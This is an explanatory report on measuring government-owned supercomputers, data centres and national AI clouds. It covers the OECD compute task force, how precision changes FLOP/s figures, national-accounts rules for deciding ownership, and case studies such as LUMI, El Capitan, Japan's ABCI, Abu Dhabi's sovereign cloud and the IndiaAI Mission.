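# Measuring government-owned supercomputers, data centres and national AI clouds across countries

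## Why governments want a count of their computing power

Government-owned compute is the computing power of supercomputers, data centres and cloud services that belong to a state rather than a company. "Compute" covers processors, memory, networking and software, since a calculation needs all of them to run. States have long bought large computers for work such as weather forecasting and particle physics. They now also buy them for artificial intelligence (AI), because most current AI systems need enormous amounts of arithmetic, both when developers build them and every time somebody uses them.

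In 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) set up a task force to measure how much computing power for AI each country has. It planned to start with the machines that governments own. Countries had not agreed which machines to count or what unit to use.

### Supercomputers, data centres and clouds

A supercomputer is a large number of processors that work on one problem at the same time over a very fast internal network. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) lists several definitions of "high-performance computing", the formal name for this kind of work, and most of them amount to spreading a job over many processors. Lux, a current example at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, has more than 4,000 AI chips in over 500 nodes (a node is roughly one server), according to Tom's Hardware's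 *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). No official size separates a supercomputer from other large computers. The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest machines, does not define the word either. It ranks systems by how fast each one solves a set of linear equations, a test called Linpack.

A data centre is the building, or part of a building, that houses computers and their storage and network equipment. Supercomputers sit in data centres, so an inventory that lists both can count the same chips twice. Many data centres hold no supercomputer, only servers doing unrelated jobs.

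A cloud lets users connect over a network to machines in somebody else's data centre and use as much capacity as each job needs. Clouds differ mainly in who runs them and for whom. The industry calls a commercial service open to any paying customer a "public cloud", but the owner is usually a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so "commercial cloud" is less confusing. A national AI cloud is AI computing that a state owns or sponsors and offers remotely to its researchers, firms or agencies. Private companies often help to run these clouds.

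### AI chips and the speed of a machine

An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly, while an AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), does a very large number of simple calculations at once. That design suits neural networks, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and image recognition. A neural network is essentially a huge collection of adjustable numbers called weights, and building and using one mostly involves multiplying and adding large tables of numbers.

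Building the network is called "training". The computer runs through example data repeatedly, adjusting the weights until the output is good enough. Running the finished model is called "inference". The weights stay fixed, and the model produces an answer from new input. One training run takes far more computing than one answer and usually needs many chips in one place with a lot of memory, whereas a phone can manage some inference by itself. But developers train a model only a few times, while users may run it millions of times, so inference typically takes more computing over a model's whole life, as the OECD points out. A country could therefore have enough computing power for training but too little for inference, or the reverse.

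Computing speed is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is a single calculation on numbers that can have a fractional part. One petaFLOP/s is 10^15 operations per second and one exaFLOP/s is 10^18. LineShine, the machine in Shenzhen that has led the TOP500 since June 2026, reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s on the Linpack test, about 80 percent of its theoretical maximum of 2.736, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). TOP500 calls the speed reached in the test Rmax and the theoretical maximum Rpeak.

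Speed also depends on precision, the number of bits the computer uses to store each number. Scientific simulations mostly use 64 bits, because small rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks need less precision, so AI work mostly uses 16 or 8 bits, and sometimes 4. Lower precision makes calculations faster, and much faster on AI chips. Lux can do 317 petaFLOP/s at 64 bits, 20 exaFLOP/s at 8 bits and 40 exaFLOP/s at 4 bits, so the same chips are about 126 times as fast at 4 bits as at 64.

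LineShine has no AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that it runs only 3.6 times faster in mixed precision than at 64 bits, which would put its mixed-precision speed near 8 exaFLOP/s. LineShine is far ahead of Lux at 64 bits, but Lux may well be faster for AI work. This comparison is loose, since Lux's 8-bit figure is a peak and LineShine's comes from a test. Anyone who wants a national total has to choose which of these figures to use before adding them up.

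### The task force and its three questions

The project began with a short concept note. The OECD's *ONE AI Compute Task Force* (2020) argued that AI rests on data, algorithms and compute, and that policy makers had given compute less attention than the other two. Keith Strier, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia who worked with governments on AI, had expressed interest in co-chairing the task force. The OECD planned to invite officials in charge of public computing, such as those at the European Commission and the US National Science Foundation, along with chip makers, cloud companies, data centre operators, consultants and academics.

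News of the launch came out in January 2021. Strier told the technology news site VentureBeat that a prime minister or president wants to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. The group would have up to 30 members, draw up a framework by the autumn and then start to gather data. It met online every three to four weeks from April 2021, and later took the name Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate.

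The three questions differ in difficulty. Finding out how much computing power a country has only takes counting, once someone has set the rules. Comparing countries requires all of them to follow the same rules. Deciding whether a country has enough requires an estimate of demand, which depends on what the government is trying to do. *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier's overview of the planned work, lists goals as different as attracting start-ups, detecting cyber-threats to critical infrastructure and responding faster to natural disasters.

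Some governments want one very large machine, on which a few teams can train the biggest models. Others spread smaller machines around. Thailand and Indonesia, for example, have supported small AI clusters at a number of universities to give more students and researchers access. The OECD calls these approaches "scaling up" and "scaling out". Two countries with the same total FLOP/s could have chosen opposite approaches, so a minister could not judge from the total whether either one had enough for its purpose.

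### Why the members wanted a single metric

Jack Clark, a former policy director at OpenAI who joined and later co-chaired the task force, compared compute with electricity and oil. Clark told VentureBeat that it would be difficult to build national and international policy around electricity and oil without measuring them. Compute is one of the main inputs to AI, so measuring it would quantify one part of a country's capacity for AI.

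The comparison with electricity explains well why a government would want a number for its computing power, but it is less helpful on whether such a number can exist. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy whichever power station produced it, whereas Lux's speed varies more than a hundredfold depending on the precision of the arithmetic.

Karine Perset, who administered the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, an office that tracks national AI policies, worried that member countries had nothing to help them work out how much computing power they had and how much they needed. Some were making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments". She also hoped that, if the group arrived at a single metric, economists could look for correlations between investment in compute and other indicators, such as income per head or income inequality. Such correlations would need careful interpretation,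 since richer countries can afford more computers.

There is some evidence that governments were planning without this information. Strier and the economist Saurabh Mishra reviewed forty national AI plans for the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*. The plans averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2 percent, dealt with compute. A word count is a crude test, and they named France, Norway, India and Singapore as exceptions with full sections on infrastructure.

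Of the 118 people who completed the expert group's 2022 survey, 27 percent said they measured their AI compute capacity and another 22 percent used some metrics irregularly. Thirty-one percent did not measure it and had no tools for doing so. The group had aimed the survey at people who knew the subject, so measurement is probably less common among organisations in general.

A sceptic might note that Nvidia, which was asking for a count, sells the chips that a government would buy if it learned that it had too few. *Computation as a National Resource*, a news item in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, notes that governments like to improve their standard metrics and that companies selling processing power have a reason to encourage them. It finds this acceptable if researchers end up with more resources. The conflict of interest seems to matter least for a plain inventory, which others can check,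 and most for judging whether a country has enough computing power.

Governments now have more reason to count their computing power. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the number of state-backed AI projects outside the United States and China rose fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't*. In September 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, invited countries such as India, Brazil and Canada to pool their computing power and investment so as to depend less on the United States and China. Such a deal is hard to negotiate without a common measure of what each country would contribute.

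### The order of work, and what the group left out

The count was to start with the data centres and supercomputers that government agencies own and operate, then move on to national AI clouds. Strier told VentureBeat that these clouds were a growing trend in Asia, Europe and the Middle East, where governments wanted to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt AI. One practical reason to start with the state's own machines is that a government can at least ask its own agencies for information, whereas private companies have no obligation to share any.

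The group left out commercial clouds, military uses of AI and edge devices, which are computers outside any data centre, such as phones, cameras, sensors and self-driving vehicles. Strier's overview was less absolute than the press account, and proposed leaving edge devices for a later task. Strier cited a prediction that 80 percent of the world's AI compute would move to them within a few years, but thought it impractical to measure trillions of them. The Folding@home project is a precedent for adding up small machines, having joined hundreds of thousands of personal gaming computers into what is in effect a very large supercomputer.

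Commercial clouds were hard to assign to a country, because a firm in one country can rent chips located in another from a company based in a third. Strier suggested that the OECD might instead record how much governments rely on such services, for example by noting which national AI plans include them and which partnerships governments have announced. Military systems were presumably excluded because of secrecy.

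Some cases were hard to classify as government or commercial computing. In December 2020 Saudi Aramco, the state-owned oil company, agreed a partnership with Google Cloud that might bring AI cloud services to Saudi businesses. The task force would have to decide whether to count it, since a state owns one of the partners but the service is commercial. Global Government Forum's *OECD audits global capacity to support government AI* (2021) added the difficulty that such partnerships may not last.

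These choices made the job feasible, but the questions are about a whole country, and the early stages of the work cover only the state's computing power. In the United States the state's part is small, and a full count of government machines would leave out those owned by five large American companies. These companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to a TOP500 statement in ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026).

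### What the OECD means by AI compute

The OECD's 2023 blueprint defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support "specialised AI workloads and applications in an efficient manner". The expert group agreed on this working definition after a year of meetings, a survey and interviews with more than 25 specialists. A stack is a set of layers that work together, so a chip without memory, networking and software does not qualify. Efficiency separates AI compute from general-purpose compute, because an ordinary processor can run a neural network but takes longer and uses more energy.

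The definition works as a description of AI compute, but it needs more detail to determine what goes on a list. It sets no minimum size, so it covers a data scientist's laptop as well as a giant cluster. It also doesn't specify how efficient a system must be, so two careful statisticians could disagree about whether to count LineShine, which has no AI chips but could still train a model.

According to the blueprint, experts can estimate what an AI system needs and what a piece of hardware can do, but the group could not define an "all-encompassing unit of AI compute" because the stacks have too many components and configurations. The first OECD figures that followed covered commercial clouds, which the 2021 plan had set aside. They used a method that Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues published in *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (2025). According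 to *The geography of AI compute*, the OECD chose commercial clouds partly because government-funded facilities often lack publicly available data.

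## Which machines count as government-owned

The task force's first stage covered machines that government agencies "own and operate", but a state can pay for a computer that a university owns, or own one that a private contractor runs. Two countries with identical machines will report different totals if one counts the machines it paid for and the other counts those it owns.

National statisticians have dealt with the same problem for hospitals, railways and power stations. They use the System of National Accounts (SNA), the international standard for calculating GDP and compiling national balance sheets. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes a companion, the Government Finance Statistics Manual, on governments' income, spending and assets. These rules apply fairly easily to computing. According to a draft chapter of the 2025 SNA, the United Nations' *Residence, institutional units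 and sectors*, new products such as cloud computing do not change how statisticians classify the organisations that supply them.

To classify a machine under these rules, a statistician has to find out who holds the legal title, who bears the risks, who operates the machine, what kind of organisation the owner is, which level of government controls that organisation, and which country the machine is in. The answers often point to different parties, which causes most of the hard cases.

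The rulebooks are changing, though not much on these points. The lists of things to check when deciding whether a government controls an organisation are the same in the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025) as in the 2008 SNA. The new SNA has been released in a pre-edited version, with a final text to follow, and countries are due to adopt it around 2029–30, according to the IMF's *SNA and BPM Implementation Plan* (2026). The IMF's *Updating the GFSM 2014* (2025) gives the end of 2027 as the date for a new finance manual. Most published accounts will therefore follow the 2008 SNA and the IMF's 2014 manual for the next few years.

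### Legal owner, economic owner and operator

The legal owner of an asset is the party that the law entitles to its benefits. The economic owner is the party that gets the benefits of using it because it has accepted the risks, according to the draft SNA text in the UK Statistics Authority's *System of National Accounts Sector Accounts Chapters* (2025). The two are usually the same party, but they differ when the legal owner has passed on the risks in return for agreed payments, as in some leases.

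Suppose a bank buys a supercomputer and leases it to a national weather service for five years, by which time the chips will be worth very little. The weather service pays nearly the whole price over the lease and bears the loss if a much better chip appears in the second year. It is therefore the economic owner, even though the bank holds the title. Statisticians call this a finance lease and record the machine as the weather service's asset. If the weather service rented the machine for only six months, the bank would bear the risk of not finding another customer. This would be an operating lease, and the machine would stay on the bank's balance sheet. Cloud capacity that a ministry rents by the hour belongs to the provider for the same reason.

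Economic ownership is a better basis for an inventory of computers than legal title. Computers lose value fast, so bearing the risk of obsolescence is a large part of owning one, and the legal owner may be a leasing company with no interest in computing. But economic ownership is hard to identify, because outsiders rarely see the contracts that allocate the risks. Anyone compiling a list from public information will therefore often record whoever announced the machine as its owner.

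A government can own a machine that a contractor operates. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, belongs to the US Department of Energy. UT-Battelle, a partnership between the University of Tennessee and the research organisation Battelle, manages the laboratory under contract and employs its staff. Frontier still counts as a central government machine because the federal government paid for it and bears the loss if it fails. A literal reading of "own and operate" would exclude Frontier and the other supercomputers at the department's contractor-run laboratories. The task force is unlikely to have intended that, since these are among the best-known government computers in the world.

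El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is also federally owned and run by a contractor. It is used mainly to help maintain American nuclear weapons, which the United States no longer tests by exploding them. The task force left out military uses of AI, and whether that excludes El Capitan depends on how the rule is worded. If the rule covers only machines that belong to a defence ministry, El Capitan still counts, because its owner, the Department of Energy, is a civilian department. If the rule covers machines used for military purposes, El Capitan is probably excluded, although much of the weapons work is physics simulation and not AI. The SNA treats defence as an ordinary activity of central government, so it includes El Capitan just as it includes Frontier.

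*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research group Epoch AI, lists El Capitan as the largest known public AI supercomputer. It puts El Capitan's speed at 22 percent of that of Colossus, owned by the AI company xAI and the fastest machine in its dataset in March 2025. The study's figure for Colossus is 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, which makes El Capitan's speed roughly 44 exaFLOP/s.

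There is a reasonable case for leaving out El Capitan, which is used for weapons work. Governments disclose very little about weapons computing, and if the United States publishes its machines while others hide theirs, a count that includes them partly measures how open each government is. But a count without El Capitan omits the largest machine the American state owns. Listing it with a mark for military use seems better than deciding in advance, because readers could then calculate the total with or without it.

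### Government bodies and state-owned companies

Whether an owner belongs to the government depends on whether the state controls it and whether it sells its output at "economically significant" prices, meaning prices that affect how much people buy and how much the organisation is willing to produce. A state-controlled organisation that gives its services away, or almost gives them away, is part of general government, while one that sells at economically significant prices is a public corporation. The public sector consists of both groups, as the United Nations' *General government and the public sector*, another draft SNA chapter, sets out.

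Computers bought by most ministries and agencies are simple to classify. These bodies usually cannot own assets or sign contracts in their own right, so statisticians treat them as parts of a single central government unit. The national total is the same whether the weather service or the interior ministry bought the computer. Other bodies have their own legal identity, accounts and budget. The IMF calls them extrabudgetary units, and they remain in general government as long as a government controls them and they do not sell at economically significant prices. Research institutes are often units of this kind, since governments sometimes prefer to keep research separate from politics.

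Control means the ability to determine an organisation's general policy or programme. For a non-profit body, the United Nations lists five factors: who appoints its officers, what its founding statute provides, what contracts it has with government, how much of its money comes from government, and who bears its risks. The European Commission lists the same five in the EU's version of the rules. For a company there are eight, including a majority of the votes, control of the board, the power to appoint key staff, special "golden" shares, regulation, being the dominant customer, and conditions attached to government loans. One factor can be enough, but sometimes it takes several, and the draft says the decision is a matter of judgement.

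HPC6, a supercomputer in northern Italy, belongs to the energy company Eni. The Italian state holds roughly 30 percent of Eni's shares, partly through the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. Because the other shares are widely spread, the state can usually win shareholder votes, and Eni itself describes the finance ministry as having de facto control. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned enterprises cover companies that the state controls, through either a majority of the voting rights or an equivalent degree of influence, so a company can qualify even if the state holds less than a majority.

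If the state does control Eni, HPC6 is in the public sector but not in general government, because Eni sells oil, gas and electricity at market prices. Including it would add a lot to Italy's total, since HPC6 reached about 478 petaFLOP/s on the Linpack test, more than most government research machines in Europe. Whether to count it depends on the purpose of the measurement. A study of the state's overall weight in the economy would include HPC6, but an estimate of the computing power the government could direct to public research at short notice would not, because Eni uses the machine to look for oil and gas. Eni itself owns HPC6, and the state is one of Eni's shareholders, so calling the machine state-owned is imprecise.

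For bodies set up to provide computing, the price test is harder to apply than the control test. As a rule of thumb, an organisation sells at real prices if its sales cover at least half of its production costs over several years. A state-owned company that runs data centres only for ministries, with no private competitor allowed to bid, will usually fail the test even if its sales meet that threshold, and its machines then count as the government's own. A national computing company that also sells to private firms could pass or fail.

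Small accounting choices can move such a company across the line. For example, a company with sales of €55 million a year and costs of €100 million, mostly electricity, staff and chip depreciation, would cover 55 percent of its costs and count as a public corporation. The IMF's *Boundary between government-controlled nonmarket producers engaged in nonfinancial activities (government units)* proposes a standard way to include a return on an organisation's capital, calculated from the cost of its debt and equity. If that return came to €15 million, sales would cover only 48 percent of costs, and all the company's machines would move into general government even though the machines themselves had not changed. Computing companies are more exposed to this than most because they need so much capital.

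The IMF also acknowledges that one country may classify a body as a public corporation while another classifies a similar body as government. Countries that responded to its consultation found long-established organisations easy to classify and had most difficulty with new ones, which include nearly all national AI companies. Respondents also favoured decision trees that combine the 50 percent ratio with other criteria, which should reduce the differences between countries but not remove them. The IMF had finished this consultation by July 2026, according to its *GFSM 2014 Update Progress* (2026), but the new manual is still some way from publication.

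In many countries, the term "state-owned enterprise" covers both general government bodies and public corporations, according to the IMF's *Methodological guidance on compilation and analyzing SOE data*. Central banks mostly don't charge economically significant prices, but the SNA classes them as financial corporations because of their role in the financial system. A strict count of general government would therefore omit a central bank's data centre, which most people would consider clearly state-owned.

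### Which level of government

General government has central, state and local levels. The IMF's *Further defining and subclassifying extrabudgetary units* proposes classifying a body under the level that controls it. Who paid for the body is only one piece of evidence about control. Social security funds often have sizeable data centres for pension and health records. The SNA lets countries show these funds as a separate group or include them in the level of government they belong to, so a comparison of central governments alone could include these data centres in one country and not in another.

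Counting only the machines that central governments own would undercount countries where regions and cities build computers. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, reports that municipalities in China own a network of data centres. In a more centralised country, a national agency might own the same capacity. Countries can be compared fairly only if each reports the machines owned by every level of government.

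The JUPITER supercomputer in western Germany involves three levels of government. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, owns it and paid half of the cost. The German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia each paid a quarter. The Jülich research centre houses and runs the machine. The centre is legally a limited company, but it counts as a government body for statistical purposes because the federal government and the state own it and it doesn't sell most of its research.

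JUPITER is supranational if machines are classified by legal title. If they are classified by funding, half of it is supranational, a quarter belongs to central government and a quarter to a state. If they are classified by operator, the whole machine is assigned to the German federal government, which holds most of the shares in the centre that runs it. The choice of rule would not affect the world total as long as only one of these owners reports the machine, but two of them might, and it would then be counted twice.

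### Where the machine stands and where its owner is resident

A count by territory includes the machines located in a country, while a count by residence includes the machines whose economic owners are resident there, wherever the machines are. For example, suppose a country's science ministry owns a 100 petaFLOP/s machine at home and a 50 petaFLOP/s machine in a neighbouring country, and an international organisation owns a 300 petaFLOP/s machine in the ministry's country. That country's total can correctly be reported as 400 petaFLOP/s by territory or 150 petaFLOP/s by residence.

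The OECD has left policy makers to decide whether compute is "domestic" if it has a foreign owner or operator, or if it is in another country. Totals by location and by owner suit different purposes. A machine draws electricity where it is located, and the legal power to inspect it or shut it down also depends mostly on location. The power to decide who uses it depends mostly on ownership.

For companies, the two counts usually agree. The SNA treats an organisation as resident where it has its centre of predominant economic interest, and a company that runs a site abroad for a year or more normally counts as a resident of the host country at that site. An American firm's data centre in Finland is therefore part of the Finnish economy under both counts. To call it American, a statistician would also need to trace who ultimately controls the firm.

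A government is resident in its own country wherever it keeps its computers. The System of National Accounts also counts embassies, military bases and scientific stations abroad as part of the home country's territory, provided the host government has formally agreed to them. A supercomputer at an American base in Germany would therefore be on US territory in the national accounts, although it is physically in Germany. Such cases are probably rare, but a list needs to specify which meaning of "territory" it uses.

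Shared machines are a more common problem. LUMI, in Kajaani, Finland, reached about 380 petaFLOP/s on the Linpack test. CSC, a company owned by the Finnish state and Finnish universities, runs it. EuroHPC owns it but split the cost with a group of countries that includes Finland, Norway and Switzerland. EuroHPC controls half of the computing time, and the countries divide the other half roughly according to what each paid.

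Counting LUMI by territory gives Finland all 380 petaFLOP/s and Norway none. Counting it by the owner's residence gives neither country any, because EuroHPC owns the machine and the SNA puts international organisations outside every national economy, in a category called "rest of the world". Counting it by the right to use the machine gives EuroHPC 190 petaFLOP/s and divides the other 190 among Finland, Norway and the other partners. If Finland reported LUMI by territory, EuroHPC reported it as owner and Norway added its share of the time, the world total would count the machine more than twice.

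It isn't entirely clear that a body such as EuroHPC belongs with international organisations. The closest guidance is the IMF's, on agencies that regulate markets for an economic union. Such an agency counts as an international organisation if it does not sell at real prices, and as a public corporation of the country where it is resident if it does. The reasoning seems to extend to EuroHPC, which is not a regulator but gives most of its computing time to researchers without charge. The guidance has had little use so far. It was written for agencies that a union controls and that both regulate markets and pay out subsidies, and no country that answered the IMF's consultation knew of one.

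When a business such as an airline, a pipeline or a hydroelectric plant on a border river operates across countries and statisticians cannot separate its national branches, the SNA splits the whole operation proportionally between those countries. LUMI does not strictly qualify, since it stands in one place and has one owner. A proportional split would still be the fairest way to credit Norway and Switzerland, which both paid for computing power located abroad.

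Splitting LUMI among its partner countries would require each of them to disclose its share. It would also lose some information, because a calculation that needs all of LUMI cannot be run on a set of smaller national portions. The simplest solution is therefore probably to list LUMI once, under EuroHPC, and record its location and each country's share beside it. Ownership may also change, because EuroHPC can transfer a supercomputer to its host a few years after installation. LUMI would then be a Finnish machine by residence as well as by territory.

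### Universities

The British government paid for Isambard-AI, the fastest supercomputer in the United Kingdom when it opened in 2025, and the University of Bristol hosts and runs it. Whether it is government-owned depends partly on the terms of the grant. If the state would receive the proceeds of a sale and have to pay for a replacement, the state is the economic owner and the university is only the operator, as UT-Battelle is at Oak Ridge. If the university would receive the proceeds and pay for the replacement, as is usual with equipment bought from research grants, the machine is government-owned only if the university counts as part of government.

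Under the SNA, a university can fall into one of three groups. If its fees cover its current costs, statisticians group it with corporations. If they do not, it belongs to general government when government controls it, and otherwise to "non-profit institutions serving households", a sector that also includes charities, churches and trade unions. The IMF gives universities as a common example of extrabudgetary units, which suggests it expects many of them to be in general government, but only where government controls them.

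British national accounts have classified universities as non-profit institutions. This implies a judgement that the government does not determine their general policy, even though it regulates them, funds much of their research and lends students money for fees. Germany classifies its public universities as part of general government, mostly under the federal states, which provide most of their funding and pass the laws that govern them.

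If the University of Bristol is the economic owner of Isambard-AI, a count of general government would omit the UK's flagship public AI machine. The same count would include the supercomputers of the University of Stuttgart, which hosts one of Germany's national computing centres. Both classifications are correct, since British universities are more independent of government than German ones. But that difference is irrelevant to an inventory of computing power, and an OECD table that omitted Isambard-AI would not be very useful to a British minister.

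Compilers could count machines at any university, but that would include private universities such as Stanford, which no government owns. They could instead count university machines only where public money paid for most of the hardware, which requires funding data for each machine. The second option fits the purpose better because it includes Isambard-AI and leaves out a cluster that a private university bought from its endowment. But it mixes a test of funding into a count of ownership, so the result would need its own column to avoid confusion with the national accounts figure.

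### Rules based on category and funding

People who compile lists of computers have mostly not used the national accounts. Pilz and colleagues sort the machines in Epoch AI's dataset into three ownership categories. A machine is private if a company owns it and public if a government body or university owns it. It is public/private if it has owners from both sectors, or if a private project received more than 25 percent of its funding from a government.

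Epoch AI's definition is much easier to apply than the SNA's, because the owner's name is usually enough to classify a machine. Nobody has to calculate a sales-to-cost ratio or read a university's statutes. Isambard-AI, for example, counts as public however British statisticians classify the University of Bristol. But private universities also count as public, so the public share that Epoch AI reports (about 15 percent of AI supercomputer performance in 2025) combines government and academia, and the share held by government alone must be smaller.

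HPC6 belongs to Eni, a company partly owned by the Italian state. Epoch AI's rule classes the machine as private unless the government paid for a quarter of it, and a state shareholding does not count as a contribution to the cost. This might seem sensible for Italy, given how Eni uses the machine. But in countries where state-owned companies do much of the investment in data centres, the rule would leave out machines that the government controls in practice, and comparisons with countries that build through ministries would be misleading.

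The 25 percent test applies only to public funding of private machines. A cluster that a company builds with a large grant becomes public/private, but one that a university builds with half the hardware donated by a chip maker remains public, because the university is the only owner. The threshold is also too low to show control under the SNA, which treats the degree of government financing as just one indicator for non-profits and sets no fixed percentage. The test therefore works better as a sign of public funding than as a test of who owns the machine.

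Davies and Vipra define "public compute" loosely as initiatives that use government funds to give particular groups access to computing. They do not require public ownership, though some campaigners argue for it. Their definition includes supercomputers at national laboratories, AI machines for researchers, networks of smaller data centres that may be publicly or privately owned, and vouchers that people can spend with commercial cloud providers.

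Vouchers are the main thing that this definition includes and every ownership rule leaves out. Because the definition is based on access, it also seems to exclude some government-owned machines. A tax authority's own data centre gives no outside group any computing time, so it does not seem to be public compute, although it would count under any ownership rule. El Capitan is doubtful for the same reason, as it mostly serves the government's own weapons programme.

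The table shows how the rules classify the six machines, on the assumptions that the University of Bristol is the economic owner of Isambard-AI and that EuroHPC counts as a government body for Epoch AI's purposes.

| Machine | Stands in | General government under the SNA | Category under the rule of Pilz and colleagues | Public compute as Davies and Vipra define it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | United States | Yes, central | Public | Yes |
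| El Capitan | United States | Yes, central | Public | Doubtful |
| LUMI | Finland | No, supranational owner | Public | Yes |
| JUPITER | Germany | No, supranational owner | Public | Yes |
| Isambard-AI | United Kingdom | No, non-profit owner | Public | Yes |
| HPC6 | Italy | No, public corporation | Private | No |

Only Frontier clearly qualifies in every column. The strict SNA reading gives the strangest result, because it does not assign Finland, Germany and the United Kingdom the machines that their governments would mention first. A count based on that reading would need a supranational category and a separate line for publicly funded university machines to make European countries comparable with the United States.

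These differences will grow as governments put more money into private machines. Suppose a company builds a €1 billion AI cluster and receives a €300 million grant in return for giving local researchers some of the computing time. Under the SNA the machine is private, unless the grant's conditions are strict enough to amount to control. Under Epoch AI's rule it is public/private, but with a €200 million grant it would have been private. Davies and Vipra would count the scheme as public compute with either grant. Because they count the scheme itself, someone would still have to decide whether to credit the government with all of the cluster's speed, the 30 percent that the grant paid for, or only the hours that the researchers receive.

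## National AI clouds and what can be observed of them

The task force planned to count government-owned machines first, then national AI clouds. The clouds are harder to count because users see only a website and a bill, and the chips behind the service may belong to almost anyone.

Strier divided clouds into five kinds according to who runs them and for whom. A public cloud is commercial and open to any paying customer. A private cloud is open only to one organisation's business units, employees and suppliers. A government cloud is open only to agencies and their contractors, and a research cloud only to affiliated laboratories. A sovereign cloud is a state-sponsored or state-subsidised service for citizens.

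None of these definitions depends on who owns the chips. A government cloud could run on a ministry's own servers or on Microsoft's. One national programme can also fit several of the definitions, because, as Strier noted, governments increasingly build some infrastructure themselves and get the rest through partnerships with commercial cloud companies.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) found that governments had not converged on one approach, and that their aims ranged from economic competitiveness to innovation in the public interest. "National AI cloud" is therefore closer to a brand than a statistical category. A count of capacity should distinguish between hardware the state owns, services it buys on a company's hardware, and subsidies for people who rent from private providers. Japan, Abu Dhabi and India have each taken a different route.

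### Japan: the state owns the chips

Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) is the simplest case. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute under the economy ministry, built it in Kashiwa, near Tokyo, and began full operation in August 2018. The company AIST Solutions runs it, according to ABCI's website. AIST upgraded the system in 2021 and again in January 2025.

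The current version, ABCI 3.0, has 766 servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, or 6,128 chips in total, and a peak speed of 6.22 exaFLOP/s at 16-bit precision, by AIST's figures. The OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026), which an analyst added to its policy database in July, lists the same number of chips, so the machine does not seem to have grown since the upgrade. ABCI 3.0 mainly serves Japanese companies, universities and public bodies, particularly national research institutes and start-ups.

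ABCI charges its users in points. Its *Advance Notice* (2026) describes a discount on use between July 2026 and March 2027 for teams that develop very large models. A team must book at least 32 servers (256 chips, or about 4 percent of the machine) for at least 90 consecutive days. It pays 229.5 points per server per day instead of 270, so the smallest booking costs about 661,000 points. The operator pays no compensation if it limits the servers' power to keep the system stable, so a team can reserve 256 chips and get less than their full speed.

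ABCI counts as government-owned compute if AIST is considered a government body, because the state paid for the chips and will presumably bear the loss when they become obsolete.

### Abu Dhabi: a government service on a company's cloud

Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement sponsors the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, and Oracle, an American software and cloud company, runs it. NVIDIA also names Deloitte, a consultancy, and Core42 as the department's partners. Core42 is part of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group.

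In November 2025, Oracle announced a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in its Abu Dhabi cloud region (Oracle, 2025). These chips are a generation newer than Japan's H200s. A cloud region is a group of linked data centres in one area, and customers choose which region runs their work. Oracle named government as one of the intended users, along with energy, finance, healthcare, logistics, aviation and telecoms.

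It is unclear how much of this cluster the government can use. Converge Digest's *Oracle and NVIDIA Power Abu Dhabi’s US$3.5B Sovereign AI* reports that the state's service runs on a Dedicated Region, a copy of Oracle's cloud that Oracle installs for a single customer. In its own announcement, Oracle places the 4,000 chips in its ordinary Abu Dhabi region and expects many industries to use them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of state-backed projects, lists both locations. The government may have the use of all the chips if they are in a dedicated region, but it is one customer among many if they are in the ordinary region.

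The number of chips can't be reliably estimated from the project's budget either. The budget is 13 billion dirhams ($3.54 billion), or about $885,000 for each of the 4,000 announced chips, many times what a Blackwell chip costs. Most of the money must therefore pay for something else, such as software, services, buildings or unannounced chips, and an estimate based on the budget would be far above 4,000.

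CNAS describes the department as the project's "government owner" and Oracle as the cloud's operator, but a government can own a project without owning its hardware. If Oracle can rent the chips to another customer when the contract ends, Oracle is their economic owner. If the government has to pay for nearly their whole useful life, the deal is closer to a finance lease, and the state is their economic owner. Core42 supplies infrastructure underneath Oracle's cloud and may own some of that infrastructure.

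### India: a subsidy for renting private chips

The IndiaAI Mission offers access to many more chips than either of the others. In March 2026 a minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament that the mission had "onboarded" 38,231 chips, according to NewKerala's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Start-ups and academics can rent a chip for about 65 rupees an hour, less than one US dollar. The mission had approved 190 projects, including 78 with government bodies and 46 with start-ups and small businesses.

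The programme's original target was 10,000 chips, and it passed 18,000 in its early phases, according to a July 2026 Business Standard report. In February 2026 the government announced a plan to add 20,000 more, which Elets eGov reported would bring the total to 58,000. The government's Digital India website, last updated in November 2026, still lists more than 38,000, so the official total does not yet include the extra chips.

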